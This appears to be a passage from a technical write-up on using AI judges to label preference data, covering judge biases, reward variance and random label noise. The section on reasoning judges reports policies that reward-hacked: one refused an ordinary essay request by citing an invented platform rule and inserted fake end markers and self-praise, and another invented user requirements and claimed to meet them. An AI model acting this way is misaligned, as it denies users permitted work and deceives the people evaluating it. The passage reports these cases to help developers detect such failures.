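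The bias can also extend to models that have learned from the judge's text. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studies cases in which the model that generates training data is related to the model that later evaluates the model trained on it. The generator and the judge may be the same model, one may be fine-tuned from the other or trained on its outputs, or they may belong to the same family.

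In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts. The team fine-tuned two base models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, on each set of answers. They then compared these student models with one another, using GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama as judges.

The leakage score measures how much better each student does with its own teacher as the judge. Suppose a GPT-4o student beats a Gemini student 60 per cent of the time when GPT-4o judges and 40 per cent when Gemini does. The GPT-4o student's average win rate is 50 per cent, so its win rate under GPT-4o is a fifth above average. The Gemini student's win rate under Gemini is also a fifth above its average, and the leakage score is the mean of the two, 20 per cent. The table averages the scores over AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts.

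| Teachers, also used as judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The score depends on differences between two judges, so it would be near zero if both favoured the same style. The near-zero scores in the last row therefore don't show that GPT-4o and Llama are unbiased. In further tests, leakage grew with the proportion of training data that came from the related model, and it was worst on subjective questions. It was also worst in the smallest students. Li and colleagues suspect this is because small models mainly pick up repeated surface features such as format.

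These students learned by supervised fine-tuning, but a similar problem can arise with preference data. If a model related to the judge wrote some of the candidates, they may win too often, and the policy learns their style. If the same judge then evaluates the policy, the bias looks like progress. Developers can avoid this by choosing a judge that belongs to a different model family from the models that write the responses. When that is impractical, they can have a second, unrelated judge relabel a sample and check whether models related to the first judge win less often. The final evaluation should use a judge unrelated to both the labelling judge and the models that wrote the responses.

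### Agreement with the user

A judge may reward a response for agreeing with the user, whether or not the user is right. To test this, the developer can take factual questions with known answers and add a sentence to each giving the user's opinion. The judge compares the same correct and incorrect responses twice, once with the user favouring the correct answer and once with the user favouring the incorrect one. Only the opinion differs, so it accounts for any fall in accuracy. If accuracy is 90 per cent in the first case and 70 per cent in the second, changing the opinion changes the verdict on at least a fifth of the pairs.

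The test works less well for questions of taste or personal circumstances, where a good answer should take account of the user's views. For factual questions, the developer can remove the opinion from the judge's prompt, or keep only the pairs whose label stays the same when the opinion is reversed. If the developer ignored this bias, DPO would amplify agreement with the user, as with the compliments in the earlier example.

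### Citations

In both datasets that Hou and colleagues studied, human labellers could open the cited sources, while the AI judges saw only the text of the responses. The table shows by how many percentage points a response's chance of winning changes when its lead on a feature grows by one standard deviation. A dash means the effect was not statistically significant.

| Dataset and feature | People | Llama | Gemma | Qwen | Skywork-Critic |
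|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciArena: more varied sources | +1.8 | +7.5 | +5.2 | +6.2 | +7.0 |
| SciArena: more citations | −3.5 | −2.1 | – | – | −12.8 |
| ResearchQA: more varied sources | +11.7 | +7.8 | +8.8 | – | – |
| ResearchQA: more citations | −6.5 | – | – | – | – |
| ResearchQA: citations that don't match the reference list | −10.1 | – | – | – | – |

On 12,249 pairs from SciArena, the AI judges gave the variety of sources about three to four times as much weight as people did. On ResearchQA, people penalised citations missing from the reference list and listed references that the text never cited, but the judges did not do so reliably. The ResearchQA dataset is small, so the analysis may have missed some real effects.

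Hou and colleagues also corrupted the reference lists. Shuffling the words in the titles or changing the years lowered the judges' preference for a response by 5.9 to 20.1 points. Attaching the web links to the wrong titles lowered it by only 2 to 4 points. All four judges penalised wrong past years more than future ones, although a future publication date is obviously impossible. So the judges were sensitive to the changes, but it is doubtful that they checked whether the citations were valid.

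A developer can run the same test on a few hundred responses by swapping in sources that exist but don't support the claim. If the verdicts hardly change, the judge needs access to the cited documents and instructions for checking them. A short program can find citations without a matching reference, so the judge isn't needed for that. Hou and colleagues did not train a policy on these labels, but a policy trained on them could plausibly learn to cite many different papers regardless of their content.

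### Whether benchmark accuracy predicts a good training signal

Judge benchmarks are useful for shortlisting judges, but a higher score does not necessarily produce a better policy. RewardBench 2 scores predict how well a reward model picks the best of several responses, but they are much less useful for predicting the result of PPO training.

A judge's benchmark score may also be a poor guide to how well it labels data for DPO. Melikidze and colleagues compared possible judges on RewardBench 2, where a reward model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series scored higher than the prompted language models. But when they used its scores as labels in early experiments, the fine-tuned models became significantly worse, so they chose Qwen 3 235B, a prompted model with a lower benchmark score. They give no figures for these experiments and don't investigate the cause.

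One possible cause is that the benchmark and the labelling task require different skills. RewardBench 2 mostly tests whether a reward model can pick out the correct response. A judge that selects both the chosen and rejected responses in a pair must also rank bad responses against each other, using responses from the developer's own pool of models.

### Accurate scores that barely differ

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that reinforcement learning can be very slow even with a perfectly accurate reward model, if the model gives nearly the same score to all the responses that the policy is likely to write.

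Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. The speed of learning also depends on the reward variance, which is the average squared distance between a response's score and the policy's mean score for that prompt. If each response has its own adjustable entry in a table, and we ignore the KL penalty, the policy gradient changes a response's entry in proportion to

probability of the response × (its score − the mean score)

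Suppose again that the policy writes A, B and C, ranked from best to worst, with probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The first reward model scores them 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50, which is the correct order. The second gives 0.8, 0.9 and 0, so it wrongly puts B above A.

| Reward model | Pairs in the right order | Reward variance | First update for A | First update for B | First update for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
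| Accurate, narrow scores | 3 of 3 | 0.000045 | +0.0015 | +0.0015 | −0.003 |
| Less accurate, wide scores | 2 of 3 | 0.18 | +0.045 | +0.165 | −0.21 |

The less accurate model raises A 30 times as fast and lowers C 70 times as fast, so it may well produce the better policy for a fixed training budget. With enough training, however, its mistake leads the policy to favour B, whereas the accurate model leads the policy towards A.

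Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to

1 / (reward variance)^(1/3)

Reducing the variance a thousandfold therefore makes this minimum time ten times as long. The bound holds for ordinary language models, though it assumes exact gradients and very small training steps. The proof that an accurate reward model can perform worse than an inaccurate one uses the simpler table. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, a proxy reward could train a policy better than the true reward did if the proxy had a higher variance.

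A developer can meaningfully compare the variance of different reward models only after putting their scores on a common scale, because multiplying every score by ten raises the variance a hundredfold. The variance also depends on the policy. A reward model may easily separate the varied answers of weak models but give almost identical scores to everything a strong policy writes. This could be one reason reward models that score well on benchmarks sometimes fail with a particular policy.

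To check for low reward variance, the developer has the policy write perhaps eight responses to each of several hundred prompts and measures how much the scores vary within each prompt. The result matters less for offline DPO, because its labels don't record how far apart the two responses scored. Low reward variance therefore can't by itself explain why the Skywork labels did badly.

### What policies learn from judges that reason

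A judge that reasons before giving a verdict usually scores higher on benchmarks than one that answers immediately. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether such judges also train better policies. They defined gpt-oss-120b's scores as correct and trained smaller judges to imitate it. This gave both the judges and the policies a fixed target.

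The gold-standard judge scored responses from the Tülu 3 preference data from 0 to 9. The researchers used about 164,000 of these examples to train Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters as judges. They trained some to output the score directly, and trained others first to reproduce the gold-standard judge's written reasoning, then with reinforcement learning that rewarded accurate scores. Each judge supplied the rewards for training three small policies, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the gold-standard judge scored the policies' responses to 1,000 held-out prompts. The table gives each judge's agreement with the gold standard, corrected for chance, where 100 is perfect.

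| Judge | Agreement with gold standard | Gold-standard scores of the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Eventually fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with written criteria | 89.7 | Eventually fell |
| 4B, reasoning learned from the gold standard | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning learned from the gold standard | 89.3 | Kept rising |
| 4B, reasoning learned by reinforcement only | 85.1 | Eventually fell |
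| 8B, reasoning learned by reinforcement only | 86.0 | Eventually fell |

Almost every policy ended up with nearly the highest possible score from the judge used to train it. With judges that didn't reason, the gold-standard score dropped as the policies learned to exploit the judge's errors, a problem known as reward hacking. Larger judges only delayed the drop, and a KL penalty did not prevent it. The 14-billion-parameter judge agreed with the gold standard more often than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did, yet the policies it trained scored worse on the gold standard. Agreement on a fixed set of responses was therefore a poor guide to what would happen when a policy was trained to maximise the judge's score.

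The success of the reasoning judges was also misleading. Between about 700 and 1,000 steps into training, the policies' scores began to climb much faster. When the researchers read the outputs, they found that the Llama policy had stopped answering requests. Its response to a request for an essay about habits that lead to success began with a refusal, which said that platform rules forbade such writing. Then came text that appeared to mark the end of the response, praise for the refusal and an invented rule that banned exactly what the user had asked for. All of the more than 100 outputs they inspected followed this strategy. The researchers rewrote the gold-standard judge's instructions several times to warn against it, but the judge still gave such responses high scores.

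The trick also worked on a different judge. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, where GPT-4.1 compares responses with those of a baseline model, the Llama policy scored 89.6 per cent, close to the 92.4 per cent of OpenAI's much stronger o3. It scored only 39.1 per cent on the harder general prompts. But another Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs, scored 90.8 per cent on creative writing and 86.2 per cent on the harder prompts. This second policy had learned to add invented requirements to the user's request and then claim to have met them, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as the user's own.

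Reasoning helped only when the small judges had learned it from the gold-standard judge. They may have learned its weaknesses along with its criteria, in which case a policy that got undeserved high scores from a small judge would get them from the gold-standard judge too. That would explain the results even if the reasoning judges were no better at assessing quality. The experiment used long runs of online reinforcement learning, which gave the policies many chances to find a weakness. A single round of offline DPO gives them far fewer, but repeated rounds with the same judge increase the risk again.

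### A test before labelling at scale

The following procedure takes a few hundred reference labels and a small training run. The numbers are starting points, and a project with higher stakes should use more.

1. **Collect a realistic sample.** Take about 500 pairs from the prompts and models that the full dataset will use. Get reference labels from known answers where they exist and from careful people elsewhere. With 500 pairs and an accuracy of 80 per cent, the margin of error is about 3.5 points either way.

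2. **Split the accuracy by feature.** Calculate it separately for pairs in which the better response is the longer one and pairs in which it is the shorter one. If the figures are 88 and 72 per cent, the overall 80 per cent conceals a length bias. Repeat this for formatting and for responses written by the judge's relatives.

3. **Swap the order of every pair.** Count how many verdicts change and whether the changes favour one position.

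4. **Alter pairs that the judge got right.** Pad the worse response, add headings to it, make the user agree with it or give it false citations, one change at a time. Compare the number of flips with the number after a neutral paraphrase.

5. **Correct and retest.** Apply the corrections for any bias that shows up, then repeat the relevant tests on new pairs. Retesting on the old ones would make a correction tuned to those pairs look better than it is.

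6. **Train a small policy.** Label a few thousand pairs with each of the two best judges and train the same starting model on both sets. Compare the results using an unrelated judge and benchmarks with known answers, and check whether response length, formatting or refusal rates have shifted. For online reinforcement learning, measure the reward variance first and run the trial long enough for reward hacking to appear.

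7. **Read the outputs.** Fifty responses from the trained policy take an hour or two to read. In the reasoning-judge experiment, two strong AI judges rewarded a policy that refused to write an essay, and a person would have noticed the problem on the first page.

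## What random label errors do to the trained model

A judge with no bias still makes mistakes. The simplest model of them is a random flip: with probability ε, the flip rate, the dataset records the reverse of the correct label, whatever the pair contains. If correct labels would favour a response with probability p, the recorded labels favour it with probability

(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

The first term covers correct labels in its favour, and the second covers labels that favoured the other response until a flip reversed them. Rearranging gives

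recorded probability − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½)

When ε is 0.2, each preference probability is 60 per cent as far from 0.5 as it would be without label errors. The better response still gets most of the labels as long as ε is below 0.5. At 0.5 the labels contain no information about which response is better, and above 0.5 the worse response gets most of them.

### How flips shrink margins

A reward model or a DPO-trained policy learns the logarithm of the odds in the recorded labels, so flips shrink its margins.

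| Correct preference | True margin | Margin at ε = 0.1 | Margin at ε = 0.2 | Margin at ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 40 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 90 to 10 | 2.20 | 1.52 | 1.05 | 0.32 |
| 99 to 1 | 4.60 | 2.11 | 1.35 | 0.40 |

Random label errors shrink large margins proportionally more than small ones. At a flip rate of 0.2, the smallest margin keeps about 60 per cent of its size and the largest less than 30 per cent. Because a fifth of the labels are flipped even when the choice is obvious, no response can win more than 80 per cent of them, which corresponds to a margin of ln 4, or 1.39. The difference between the margins in the last two rows falls from 2.4 to 0.3, so a reward model trained on these labels can still separate good responses from bad ones but can barely separate good from excellent.

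Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, proved that the same formula applies to reward models and to DPO. They also checked it on a single pair of responses whose correct label never varied. With 20 per cent of the labels flipped, the trained reward model gave the better response an 80 per cent chance of winning, and with 40 per cent flipped it gave 60 per cent. The implicit reward of a DPO-trained policy behaved the same way.

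A DPO-trained policy can still be right more often than its labels, because DPO raises the odds to the power 1/β. With β at 0.5, as in the earlier example of an 80–20 split, and a clear preference, the policy writes the better response 94 per cent of the time at a flip rate of 0.2 and 69 per cent of the time at a flip rate of 0.4.

For small margins, flips have almost the same effect as dividing β by 1 − 2ε, so a β of 0.1 acts like 0.17 when ε is 0.2. This suggests lowering β to compensate. Wu, Xie and colleagues tried this in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), training a policy to write positive film reviews with 40 per cent of the labels flipped, but it still fell short of one trained on the original labels. A smaller β enlarges all the margins together, along with any chance errors in what the policy has learned, so it can't restore the difference between a clear preference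 and a very clear one.

Random label flips can reverse the learned order of two responses that the dataset doesn't compare directly. Suppose responses W, X, Y and Z have rewards of 4.6, 4.4, 2.2 and 0, and the dataset compares W with Z, X with Y, and Y with Z. At a flip rate of 0.2, W's learned margin over Z falls from 4.6 to 1.35. X's margin over Y and Y's margin over Z each fall from 2.2 to 1.05, which puts X 2.1 above Z. A reward model with a separate score for each response would therefore rank X above W, even with unlimited labels. Direct comparisons of W with X would counteract this, as would features that the responses share.

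### How flipped pairs affect training

At the first step of DPO, every pair has the same weight. If 20 per cent of the labels are flipped, those pairs push the policy in the wrong direction and cancel the push from another 20 per cent, so the net push is 60 per cent of its usual size. This fits Wu and colleagues' film-review results, in which policies trained for one pass with 10 or 30 per cent of the labels flipped moved away from the reference model more slowly. Some of the damage from noise in a run of fixed length may therefore be slower training.

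The flipped pairs then gain influence, because DPO gives more weight to pairs that the policy orders differently from the label. Once the policy has learned a margin of 2 for a certain kind of pair, a correctly labelled example has a weight of 0.12 and a flipped one 0.88. With a fifth of the labels flipped, the flipped pairs lower the margin with a total weight of 0.2 × 0.88, or 0.18, while the correct pairs raise it with 0.8 × 0.12, or 0.10. The margin therefore shrinks until it reaches 1.39, where the two totals are equal.

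In *CompassDPO*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) observed a similar concentration when they trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on safety preferences. Over three passes through the data, a small group of pairs supplied a growing share of each update, while accuracy on held-out pairs stalled or fell. This doesn't prove those pairs were mislabelled, and the paper accepts that many pairs with a high loss may just be difficult.

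The balance at 1.39 also depends on the network learning a general rule. Most datasets contain each pair only once, so a large network can memorise the labels instead, including the wrong ones. If every preference is otherwise clear, a model that has learned the right rule and memorised nothing has an average loss of 0.50 at a flip rate of 0.2, and 0.67 at 0.4, only slightly below the starting value of 0.69. If the training loss falls well below the level for its flip rate while the held-out loss rises, the model is probably memorising.

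### How many more labels noise requires

Random errors average out, so a developer can compensate for them with more labels. Suppose correct labels favour a response by 60 to 40. With n labels, the recorded share typically differs from its expected value by about 0.5/√n. With 100 clean labels this chance error is 0.05, half the response's lead of 0.10 over an even split. At a flip rate of 0.2 the lead is only 0.06, so the chance error has to fall to 0.03, which takes 278 labels. In general, the developer needs

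1 / (1 − 2ε)²

times as many labels. The factor is 1.6 at a flip rate of 0.1, 2.8 at 0.2, 6.3 at 0.3 and 25 at 0.4. The labels needn't all be for the same pair, because a network combines evidence from similar pairs.

Random flips multiply the number of labels needed by a larger factor when the developer wants to measure the size of a clear preference. For a 90–10 preference and a flip rate of 0.2, estimating the margin equally well takes about six times as many labels as it would without flips, because clean labels for such a pair vary little. Finding out which response is better takes few labels with or without flips.

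Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, derive the same factor for a trained policy. They prove that its shortfall in average reward, compared with the best policy, is at most proportional to

1 / (1 − 2ε) · √(d/n)

where d is the number of trainable parameters and n the number of pairs. To keep this limit constant as ε rises, n has to grow by 1/(1 − 2ε)².

The proof is for a modified loss that corrects for a known flip rate, not for plain DPO. With unlimited data, the modified loss leads to the policy that clean labels would have produced. Extra labels help plain DPO get the order right, but its margins stay too small even with unlimited data. The result also assumes that the policy is a linear model on fixed features, which amounts to training only the last layer of a network, and that the reference model's responses cover those features well. For a full neural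 network, the bound has an extra term that more data doesn't remove. The bound is also an upper limit on the error, so it doesn't rule out success with fewer labels.

### How much noise datasets already contain

Wang and colleagues put the usual share of noisy pairs in real datasets at 20 to 40 per cent, citing a 2024 study by Gao, Alon and Metzler on the effects of preference noise. The upper end is hard to reconcile with how often labellers agree. The earlier calculation, which assumes independent mistakes, gives 68 per cent agreement between two labellers at a flip rate of 0.2 and 52 per cent at 0.4. In the studies of summaries and general instructions described earlier, people agreed on 66 to 77 per cent of pairs, which implies a flip rate between 0.13 and 0.22. This estimate is rough, because it is inflated by counting every difference of taste as a mistake and lowered by missing the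 mistakes that labellers share.

Existing noise complicates any experiment in which researchers flip labels on purpose. If a dataset starts with a flip rate δ and they flip a further share ε at random, then

1 − 2 · (total flip rate) = (1 − 2δ)(1 − 2ε)

Randomly flipping 20 per cent of labels when 15 per cent are already wrong gives an error rate of 29 per cent, not 35, because some flips correct wrong labels. The existing errors alone double the number of labels needed, the added flips alone multiply it by 2.8, and together they multiply it by nearly six. Because "0 per cent flips" counts only added errors, results reported at that level rarely come from clean data.

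### What happens when researchers flip labels

Two experiments with plain DPO seem to conflict on how much harm flipped labels do. Wu and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's HH dataset, about 170,000 conversations with labels for helpfulness or harmlessness. They measured accuracy on held-out pairs and, at two of the flip rates, how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's response to the dataset's chosen response. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) includes a test on step-by-step plans for everyday goals, such as seeing a film. The researchers trained PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model, on about 60,000 pairs of plans and compared its plans with those of the larger PaLM 2-L.

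| Experiment and measure | No added flips | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH, accuracy on held-out pairs | 63.6 | 62.3 | 61.3 | 58.5 | 55.2 |
| HH, win rate | 54.4 | – | – | – | 49.0 |
| Everyday plans, win rate | 83.2 | 83.0 | 81.5 | 79.6 | – |

On HH, flipping 40 per cent of the labels removed more than 60 per cent of the policy's advantage over random guessing. On the plans, DPO on the original labels raised the win rate by 35.4 points, from the fine-tuned starting model's 47.7 per cent to 83.1 per cent. Flipping 30 per cent of the labels removed only a tenth of that gain.

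The highest flip rates differ, which explains part of the contrast. If we adjust for the extra labels needed to offset the noise, 170,000 pairs with 40 per cent flipped are equivalent to about 6,800 with none flipped, while 60,000 pairs with 30 per cent flipped are equivalent to about 9,600. The same calculation explains why accuracy on HH fell faster at higher flip rates. Flipping the first 10 per cent leaves the equivalent of 109,000 pairs, which is still plenty, but going from 30 to 40 per cent cuts the equivalent from 27,000 to 6,800.

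The tasks also differ in difficulty. After DPO on unflipped labels, the planning policy agreed with the judge's ranking on 94 per cent of held-out pairs from the same sources as the training pairs, while the HH policy agreed on 63.6 per cent. Most of the planning pairs paired a human-written plan with one from PaLM 2-L, so a few consistent differences between the two may have been enough to predict the label. A policy can still learn a pattern repeated across 60,000 pairs when many of the labels are randomly flipped.

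The original planning labels probably contained less noise, at least by the test's standard, because PaLM 2-L both supplied them and judged the results, so they matched the judge's preferences. People supplied the HH labels, and their errors affect both training and testing. If 15 per cent of the held-out labels are wrong, the fall in measured accuracy from 63.6 to 55.2 per cent corresponds to a fall in true accuracy from about 69 to 57 per cent.

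Finally, the planning test was less sensitive to shrunken margins because the policy wrote its plans at a temperature of zero, always taking the most likely token. If a response's lead shrinks but it remains the most likely choice, the output doesn't change. The researchers also had PaLM 2-L compare the last few checkpoints of each run and kept the best, which may have screened out policies that had begun to fit the wrong labels. With 861 test goals and one run per setting, each win rate has a margin of error of about 2.5 points, so even the fall from 83.2 to 79.6 is barely distinguishable from chance.

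### Reward models and DPO under the same noise

Wang and colleagues tested reward modelling and DPO with the same flipped labels, using two small open models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-3-1.7B, and two datasets, the helpfulness part of HH and a set of Reddit post summaries. To test a reward model, they had the fine-tuned starting model write 20 responses to each prompt and the reward model pick one. GPT-5 then compared the chosen response, or the DPO-trained policy's response, with the starting model's default response. The table shows win rates in per cent for the ordinary losses at added flip rates of 0, 20 and 40 per cent.

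| Model and task | Reward model: 0% | 20% | 40% | DPO: 0% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, helpfulness | 80.0 | 78.3 | 69.7 | 85.4 | 80.4 | 69.8 |
| Llama, summaries | 79.4 | 76.4 | 69.1 | 72.2 | 64.6 | 56.1 |
| Qwen, helpfulness | 63.4 | 55.5 | 43.9 | 75.4 | 68.2 | 58.2 |
| Qwen, summaries | 81.3 | 76.2 | 63.3 | 73.9 | 65.4 | 54.5 |

Flipping labels hurt DPO more here than on the plans. Assuming the starting model would score 50 per cent against itself, flipping 20 per cent of the labels removed 14 to 36 per cent of DPO's gain, and flipping 40 per cent removed 44 to 81 per cent.

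Reward models lost less on average than DPO, at 4.4 points against 7.1 with 20 per cent of labels flipped, and 14.5 against 17.1 with 40 per cent. One likely reason is that the reward models were tested by picking the best of 20 responses, which depends only on the order of the scores. Smaller margins between scores do no harm in this test unless chance errors change the order, whereas DPO builds the margins into the policy. The exception was Qwen on helpfulness, where the reward model lost more than DPO. With 40 per cent of labels flipped, the responses it chose won only 43.9 per cent of comparisons, so they were worse than the model's default responses.

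Ray Chowdhury and colleagues found the opposite order of the routes when they trained a policy by reinforcement learning. They used GPT-2-large, an older and much smaller model, to continue film reviews in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. They trained on 10,000 pairs with a clear difference in sentiment. With clean labels, DPO and PPO both reached an average reward of 0.99. With 40 per cent of the labels flipped, DPO reached 0.88 and PPO 0.78. The reported spread of the scores suggests that almost every review scored close to 0 or 1, so about 12 per cent of the DPO policy's reviews and 22 per cent of the PPO policy's were negative.

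Both routes minimise the same loss on the pairs, so the difference must come from how they use the result. PPO searches for responses that score highly, including those that a noisy reward model overrates. Label noise also shrinks the reward margins, which slows PPO down. At a flip rate of 0.4, small margins fall to a fifth of their size and the reward variance to a twenty-fifth. By Razin and colleagues' bound, this makes the minimum training time almost three times as long. A developer can undo the slowdown by rescaling the rewards, but this doesn't correct any responses the reward model ranks in the wrong order.

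The DPO run on film reviews was also unstable. Its average reward was 0.93 after 200 steps, 0.72 after 400 and 0.88 from 600 onwards. The drop came before the policy had seen every training pair once, so repeated exposure to the same wrong labels can't explain it. One small task and one set of best-of-20 tests are too little evidence to recommend either method for noisy data in general.

### When errors are not spread evenly

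All these experiments flipped labels uniformly, but real judges are more likely to confuse two similar answers than to prefer gibberish to a good one. The same number of errors does less harm if they fall on pairs with a small margin in true reward. Suppose that 500 pairs have a margin of 2.20, another 500 have a margin of 0.41, and the judge mislabels 200 pairs. If the errors are uniform, 100 fall in each group, and the responses the judge prefers are worse by a total of 261 points of reward. If all 200 errors fall on the pairs with the smaller margin, the total is 82.

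Errors that become rarer as the gap widens can also leave the margins in proportion. For example, a judge's mistakes might reduce every margin to 60 per cent of its true size.

| True margin | Flip rate of this judge | Learned margin | Learned margin with uniform flips at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | 20% | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 2.20 | 14% | 1.32 | 1.05 |
| 4.60 | 5% | 2.76 | 1.35 |

The labels still follow the Bradley–Terry model, with smaller rewards. With enough data, lowering β from 0.1 to 0.06 would give exactly the policy that clean labels produce at β = 0.1, and the reversal of W and X could not occur.

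Errors on close pairs matter more once the policy is strong. If all its candidates are good, every pair is close, and the policy has only small differences left to learn. At a flip rate of 0.4, learning the order of those pairs takes 25 times as many labels as it would without errors.

Errors that depend on a pair's content do more harm than uniform ones. Suppose 30 per cent of the prompts are medical questions, and the judge reverses two-thirds of the labels on these and none of the others. The overall flip rate is again 20 per cent. But on medical questions, a 90–10 preference becomes 37–63, and the learned margin is −0.55 instead of the 1.05 that uniform flips would leave. More labels don't correct this, as with other systematic errors. Wang and colleagues extend their theory to flip rates that vary from prompt to prompt, provided every rate is below 0.5, but they don't test such noise.

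In practice, flip rates vary with content. For example, labels based on model size are much less reliable on reasoning tasks than on search tasks.

Errors tied to content are also harder to notice than uniform flips. A network can't predict uniform flips, so at a flip rate of 0.2 even a perfect model matches only 80 per cent of held-out labels. In the medical example, a model that had learned the judge's mistakes could match 90 per cent of held-out labels, if the correct preferences are clear. The more harmful dataset would therefore look cleaner when the test labels come from the same judge.

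## Separating disagreement from error

Labels conflict for at least four reasons, although the flip-rate model treats every conflict as evidence of a mistake. A labeller may carelessly misread a response. The two responses may be so close in quality that the choice is nearly arbitrary. The instructions may be unclear, so that one labeller rewards detail and another brevity. Or the labellers may understand the task the same way but want different things from an answer.

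Collecting more labels per comparison removes only the errors caused by carelessness. If each labeller independently makes a careless mistake 20 per cent of the time, a majority of three is wrong 10 per cent of the time and a majority of nine only 2 per cent. When preferences are nearly tied, more labels mainly confirm the near-tie. Which response wins hardly matters when the split is 52–48, and it takes about 2,500 labels before that lead is twice the typical chance error.

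When people read the instructions differently or want different things, more labels give a more precise estimate of the split but don't remove it. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) shows that the variance of the estimated share who prefer one response falls in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of labels. With a 60–40 split, 100 labels give the share to within about ten percentage points, and 10,000 give it to within about one.

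### What a divided vote leaves open

Suppose all labellers prefer the same response, but each independently picks the other by mistake a fifth of the time. Three labellers will then split 2–1 on 48 per cent of pairs. If nobody makes mistakes but a fifth of people consistently prefer the other response, three labellers picked at random will also split on 48 per cent of pairs. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate-speech labels with three annotators per post, acknowledges that a 2–1 split could reflect a real difference or one person's misreading.

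Collecting more anonymous votes doesn't help. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that an even split is compatible with everyone guessing, with two camps that never waver, and with everyone finding the responses equal on a form that has no such option. A "no preference" option reveals the last case. Asking the same people again separates the first two, because

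disagreement between two people − disagreement of one person with themselves = τ/2

Here τ measures persistent disagreement. It is the variance, across people, of each person's average answer when one response counts as +1 and the other as −1. In the example, two people disagree 32 per cent of the time, whether the cause is slips or steady preferences. With slips, one person asked twice also gives conflicting answers 32 per cent of the time, so the gap between the two rates is zero. With steady preferences, nobody changes their answer, so the gap is 32 percentage points. Saravanan and colleagues tested this only on simulated data, and the formula assumes that people don't remember their first answer.

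Real people often change their minds. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged pairs of answers to their own ChatGPT queries, then judged them again three days later. They preferred the same answer in 34 of the 46 cases they had first called "much better" and in 17 of the 29 they had called "slightly better". If each person has a fixed preference and errs independently each time, these figures imply error rates of 15 and 29 per cent. The sample is small enough that the difference could be due to chance, but it would also arise if more of the "slightly better" pairs were near-ties.

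Asking labellers the same question again doesn't show whether they interpreted unclear instructions differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one labeller, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Each can apply their own reading consistently, so their disagreement looks like a stable difference in values. To detect the problem, researchers need to ask labellers how they understood the criterion.

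Dropping inconsistent labellers can also change the standard that the labels reflect. Ghafouri and colleagues studied PluriHarms, a dataset of prompts that people rated for harmfulness from 0 to 100. The more consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points higher on average, and removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts. A ceiling effect may explain part of the difference in scores, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. It is still unknown whether such filtering improves a reward model.

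### What divided pairs have in common

Public datasets usually contain one combined label per pair, which hides any disagreement. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) released the individual labels for two datasets. MultiPref, the dataset from the routing experiments, has four human labels per pair. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five people scored each response from 1 to 5. The researchers counted a pair as divided if labellers preferred different responses, unless all of them saw a tie or only a slight difference. By this definition, 39 per cent of MultiPref pairs and 24 per cent of HelpSteer2 pairs were divided.

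They then read samples of divided pairs and assigned causes. A pair can have several, so the columns add up to more than 100 per cent.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt has several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
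| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both responses refuse | 20% | 0% |
| False or broken content in a response | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual taste rather than mistakes, but their evidence is weaker than it looks. They inferred the causes from the responses without asking the labellers, and they had no category for careless mistakes. If a labeller misread a pair that also differed in length, the pair could count as a disagreement about length. The researchers also didn't code pairs on which labellers agreed, many of which presumably differ in length too. The table is therefore a good guide to what divided pairs look like, but it can't show how much of the disagreement comes from carelessness.

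Their results on reward models don't depend on why labellers disagreed. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct as a reward model on the majority labels from MultiPref. On pairs where labellers agreed, the model gave the response it scored higher an average 79 per cent chance of winning. On divided pairs the figure was 80 per cent. Training on every individual label lowered these figures to 67 and 66 per cent, so the model became less confident overall but still barely distinguished divided pairs from the rest. On HelpSteer2, the reward models were only slightly less confident about divided pairs than about pairs where labellers agreed.

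A prompted AI judge behaved similarly. On MultiPref, it picked a winner in 74 per cent of the pairs that annotators disagreed on and 73 per cent of those they agreed on. A developer who uses only such a judge gets a dataset that shows little of the disagreement human annotators would have had.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

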